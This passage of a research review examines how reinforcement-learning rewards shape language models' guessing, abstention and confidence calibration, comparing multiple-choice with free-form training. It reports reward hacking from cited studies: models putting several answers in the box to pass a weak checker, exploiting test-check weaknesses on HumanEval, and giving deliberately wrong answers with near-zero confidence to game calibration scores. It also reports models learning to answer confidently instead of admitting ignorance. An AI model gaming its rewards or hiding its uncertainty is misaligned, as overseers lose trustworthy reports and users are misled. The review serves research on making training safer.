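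Taveekitworachai and colleagues' own option-trained model improved slightly on free-form questions, so option-based training does not always cause this loss. AlphaMed had trained for roughly twice as many steps and was not rewarded for layout. But when the team trained their own model for longer or dropped its layout reward, little changed, so the cause of AlphaMed's low score remains unknown.

Their free-form model was trained with a weak check that rewarded any response containing the reference answer, so it learned to put several answers in the box. This habit did carry over to another format. When the team later asked for a ranked list, the model put several answers in each entry, and only 3.59% of its lists earned credit.

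Shortcuts can also carry over between tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct exploited weaknesses in the checks in 3% of its solutions to HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The rate was 38% after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on a different coding task. Neither task involves answer options, so the result shows only that such transfer is possible.

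*Right Answer, Wrong Method* conjectures that rewarding only final answers teaches models to take shortcuts, and calls for a controlled training experiment to test this. If the conjecture is right, removing the options makes guessing harder but leaves the incentive to take shortcuts in place.

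## Whether rewarding guesses teaches overconfident answering

When a model can't work out an answer, it can guess or abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, guessing can't lower the score, because abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. This holds for both multiple-choice and free-form questions, but providing options raises the expected score of a guess.

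### One abstention among seven guesses

As an illustration that doesn't come from any of the papers, suppose GRPO samples eight rollouts on a question the policy cannot solve. Seven guess blindly and one answers "I don't know". If all seven guesses are wrong, every reward is 0 and the policy learns nothing. If at least one is right, the group average is above 0, so the abstention has a negative advantage and becomes less likely.

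| Format | Groups that discourage the abstention | Average advantage of the abstention |
|---|---|---|
| True/false | 99% | −0.93 |
| Four options | 87% | −0.51 |
| Ten options | 52% | −0.23 |
| Free-form, 1% guess rate | 7% | −0.03 |
| Free-form, impossible to guess | 0% | 0 |

A wrong guess gets the same negative advantage as the abstention. But some guesses are right, so with four options the average advantage of a guess is about +0.07, and training makes guessing more likely relative to abstaining.

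All of this assumes that the policy sometimes abstains. If it never does, training has no abstentions to discourage, or to reinforce if the reward later changes. A prompt that asks for only a letter probably makes abstentions rare from the start.

Free-form questions protect abstention only where the policy has almost no chance of being right. If each of the other seven rollouts has a 10% chance of solving the question, training discourages the abstention in 52% of groups, even when guessing is impossible. With four options and blind guesses from the rollouts that fail to solve it, the figure is 94%. At a 50% chance of solving the question, it is 99% even without options. Teaching a policy to attempt questions it can often solve is fine, but it risks making the policy stop abstaining on other questions too.

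### Penalties for wrong answers

A trainer can remove the incentive to guess by making wrong answers cost something. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c, then an answer with probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) on average. Answering beats abstaining only if

p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1/3, the threshold is 25%, so a random guess among four options gets the same average reward as abstaining. Other answer formats need different penalties for this to hold.

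| Blind guess | Average reward without a penalty | Average reward with a penalty of 1/3 | Penalty that makes the guess worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | 0.50 | +0.33 | 1 |
| Four options | 0.25 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Ten options | 0.10 | −0.20 | 1/9 |
| Free-form, 1% guess rate | 0.01 | −0.32 | 1/99 |

A policy can still gain by guessing if it can eliminate some of the options. If it rules out two of four, it has a 50% chance of being right, so guessing has an expected reward of 0.33 despite the penalty. A penalty of 1 would reduce that expected reward to zero, but it would also discourage the policy from attempting questions it has only begun to solve. On free-form questions where guesses are rarely correct, even a small penalty is enough to discourage guessing.

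*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that each fixed penalty produces only one balance between how often a model answers and how often it is right. Kalai's team suggests stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question instead. The model would be told to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, and that a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives 9. Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but the formula gives 3. They propose this for tests, and point out that some national exams already announce such penalties. If the threshold is stated, one model could in principle do best at every threshold.

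So far, models follow stated thresholds only loosely. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews several attempts. In one, leading models abstained more on multiple-choice questions as the stated penalty grew, but they didn't maximise their expected score. They did better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected value. Another model was trained by reinforcement learning with the threshold in its prompt, but its decisions were insensitive to the threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues found that a single model responded only weakly when the prompt stated the penalty. When penalties were high, training a separate model for each penalty worked better than applying a threshold from outside the model.

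The same review mentions training runs that collapsed into always abstaining. The way GRPO calculates advantages could contribute to that. In the earlier group of seven blind guesses and one abstention on a four-option question, a penalty of 1/3 for wrong answers gives guessing and abstaining the same average reward, yet the abstention's average advantage is about +0.31. When all seven guesses are wrong, the rewards differ so little that dividing by their standard deviation gives the abstention an advantage of 2.65. Without that division, the abstention's average advantage would be 0.

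### Rewards for honest confidence

Instead of choosing between answering and abstaining, a model can give an answer along with its confidence in it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a method they call RLCR, or reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right. The reward is

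reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. A correct answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

Damani and colleagues prove that, for any answer, this reward is highest on average when q equals the true chance that the answer is right. They also prove that when q is set this way, the answer most likely to be right earns the highest average reward, so the reward doesn't favor a worse answer that is easier to judge.

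When the model's stated confidence matches its probability p of being correct, the average reward is p². A blind guess among four options therefore earns 0.0625 on average if the model states 25% confidence, and −0.5 if it states 100%. RLCR still slightly rewards guessing, but only if the model labels the guess with low confidence. A user can then disregard any answer below a chosen confidence.

Some ways of scoring confidence can reward wrong answers. If a logarithmic score replaces the squared difference, a model with less than about a 65% chance of being right gets more reward on average by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani's team tested this on a small prediction game in which the model saw up to five random draws from a set of five items and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer. Under the logarithmic score, it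 learned to do so almost every time, and its accuracy was 0%, compared with 34.4% under the squared score.

Rewarding only the squared confidence score is worse still. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a model trained this way fell from 31% accuracy to below 1%. Its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated because it gave wrong answers and reported near-zero confidence in them.

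### What ordinary rewards do to stated confidence

In their main experiment, Damani's team compared RLCR with ordinary RLVR, which rewards only correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, so the correct answer was often uncertain. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets, including two multiple-choice sets.

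The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten bands of answers grouped by confidence, with zero meaning perfect calibration.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
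| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

According to the paper's abstract, ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. Calibration error did rise from 0.40 to 0.46 on the six tests other than HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, the model's confidence was already far too high, and the error fell because accuracy rose by 23 points, closer to that confidence. The lower error therefore doesn't show that the model became less confident.

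After ordinary training, the calibration error equals the share of wrong answers, 37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere, as it would for a model that always stated 100% confidence. The model's confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The same arithmetic suggests that its average stated confidence before training was about 93%, assuming it was overconfident throughout. So the base model was already badly overconfident, and correctness rewards seem to have removed what little doubt it expressed. The results after training call for some caution, because the ordinary model had never been trained to state its confidence and the team obtained a number by adding a sentence to the end of its response.

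A second pair of runs, on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, gave a similar result. Correctness rewards lowered the calibration error on mathematics from 0.39 to 0.26 but raised it on other subjects from 0.45 to 0.49. RLCR lowered it to 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects.

Prompting improved calibration much less than changing the reward did. Asking the ordinary HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence number only reduced its calibration error on that test from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR reached 0.09 without this analysis. However, RLCR models were still overconfident on unfamiliar tests, and sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

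Later work found that these training methods can also make a model's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, even as calibration improves. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), three such methods cut the calibration error from about 25% to between 8% and 14%, but the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 71–74% to 64–68%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that models trained by comparable methods came to state only a handful of distinct confidence values. Damani's team had found the opposite on HotpotQA, where RLCR separated right from wrong answers better than the base model did, so the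 effect seems to depend on the starting model or the training details. In *On the Pitfalls*, some supervised training in stating confidence before the reinforcement learning reduced the problem.

### Abstention after training without options

Damani's team trained on free-form questions, so a model can stop expressing doubt without training on multiple-choice questions. A model can also stop abstaining without such training. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used PPO to train four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. In every prompt, they invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as word problems with a key number missing.

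All four models abstained less after training. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. In one example, a trained model is asked which number was erased from a list on a blackboard, but the fact that the list started at 1 has been removed from the problem. The model assumes the list had 18 numbers and confidently answers 37.

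The proposed remedy replaces 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earns the reward. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these versions by deleting or obscuring conditions in the original problems.

| Model | Abstention on UMWP, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems | AMC23 accuracy, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
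| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 57% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 57% | 47% |

Three of the models learned to abstain far more often, and the small mathematics model needed 30% of its training problems to be unanswerable. Accuracy fell most on AMC23, while the three Qwen models lost none on MATH-500. Faulty training problems may explain some of the loss. o3-mini had edited problems to make them unanswerable, and two authors who checked a sample judged about 87% of the edits correct. Training therefore sometimes rewarded "I don't know" on a problem that still had an answer.

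Abstention also rose on unanswerable factual questions, from 1% to 94% for Qwen2.5-7B. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But all the answerable test questions were in mathematics, so a model that had started to refuse factual questions of every kind would have produced the same figure.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of questions. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises, some about unsolved problems and medical questions without the patient's details. A language model judges whether each response abstains, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

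The best-known result in *AbstentionBench* is that reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they came from. This average covers only two pairs of models, and it is weak evidence about reinforcement learning because one of the two reasoning models is a Llama trained to imitate R1. The paper provides more direct evidence by testing published checkpoints of Tulu 3 from each stage of training. Abstention fell after the stage that used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The training tasks in that stage were mathematics problems and instructions that a program can check, so multiple-choice options probably didn't cause the drop.

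When Kirichenko and colleagues let the reasoning model s1.1 think for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of altered mathematics problems and fell on another. The model often expressed doubt in its reasoning, then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found signs that reasoning models internally register when a problem has no solution, even though they fail to say so. The models in *AbstentionBench* abstained more often when given an instruction describing when to do so. These findings suggest that part of the problem is what models have learned to put in a final answer.

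### The missing comparison of formats

None of these studies varies the answer format in training. Kalai's team ran no training, Damani's and Shi's teams trained on free-form questions, and the *Tulu 3* checkpoints come from different training stages. *AbstentionBench* contains both multiple-choice and free-form questions, but they cover different subjects, so a difference in abstention between them could be due to subject rather than format.

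Kalai's team doesn't blame multiple choice in particular either. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include multiple-choice tests such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro and free-form mathematics tests. The team also argues that confident errors begin before any reinforcement learning. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

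They do reprint one result on multiple-choice questions, from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Before reinforcement learning, the probability that the model assigned to an option closely matched how often that option was right. Afterwards the match was much worse. The test was multiple-choice, but we can't infer the format of the training questions from that. The damage may also be less serious than it looks. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites earlier work in which models trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated until researchers adjusted a single temperature setting, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme.

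A brief search of preprints found no study that changes only the answer format in training and then measures calibration or abstention. The claim that multiple-choice training makes models more overconfident is therefore an inference from incentives. Options raise the chance that a guess is rewarded, which discourages the model from abstaining on questions it can't solve. How much this changes its behaviour is unknown, because free-form training already brought abstention close to zero in Shi's experiments, leaving little room for options to reduce it further.

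Answer options could also distort confidence in a way that rewards like RLCR would not correct. On four-option questions, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so a well-calibrated policy learns never to state less than 25% confidence. If it keeps that habit on free-form questions, where a blind guess is almost always wrong, it will be overconfident on the questions it is least able to answer.

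Free-form training could lead to more overconfident answers to users' questions than multiple-choice training, even though random guesses are less likely to be correct. A model trained on multiple-choice questions might learn to guess only when it sees a list of options, and still abstain when a user asks an open question. Free-form training discourages abstention in the format that most users' questions take.

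Training two copies of a model on the same questions, one with answer options and one without, could also settle this, if the model abstains fairly often before training and some of the free-form test questions are unanswerable. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) is a useful template because its training runs use the same questions in the same order, with the same number of updates and rollouts, but vary the confidence thresholds and how the learning signal is calculated. Researchers would also need to compare checkpoints with similar accuracy, since a model that can answer more questions correctly should abstain on fewer.
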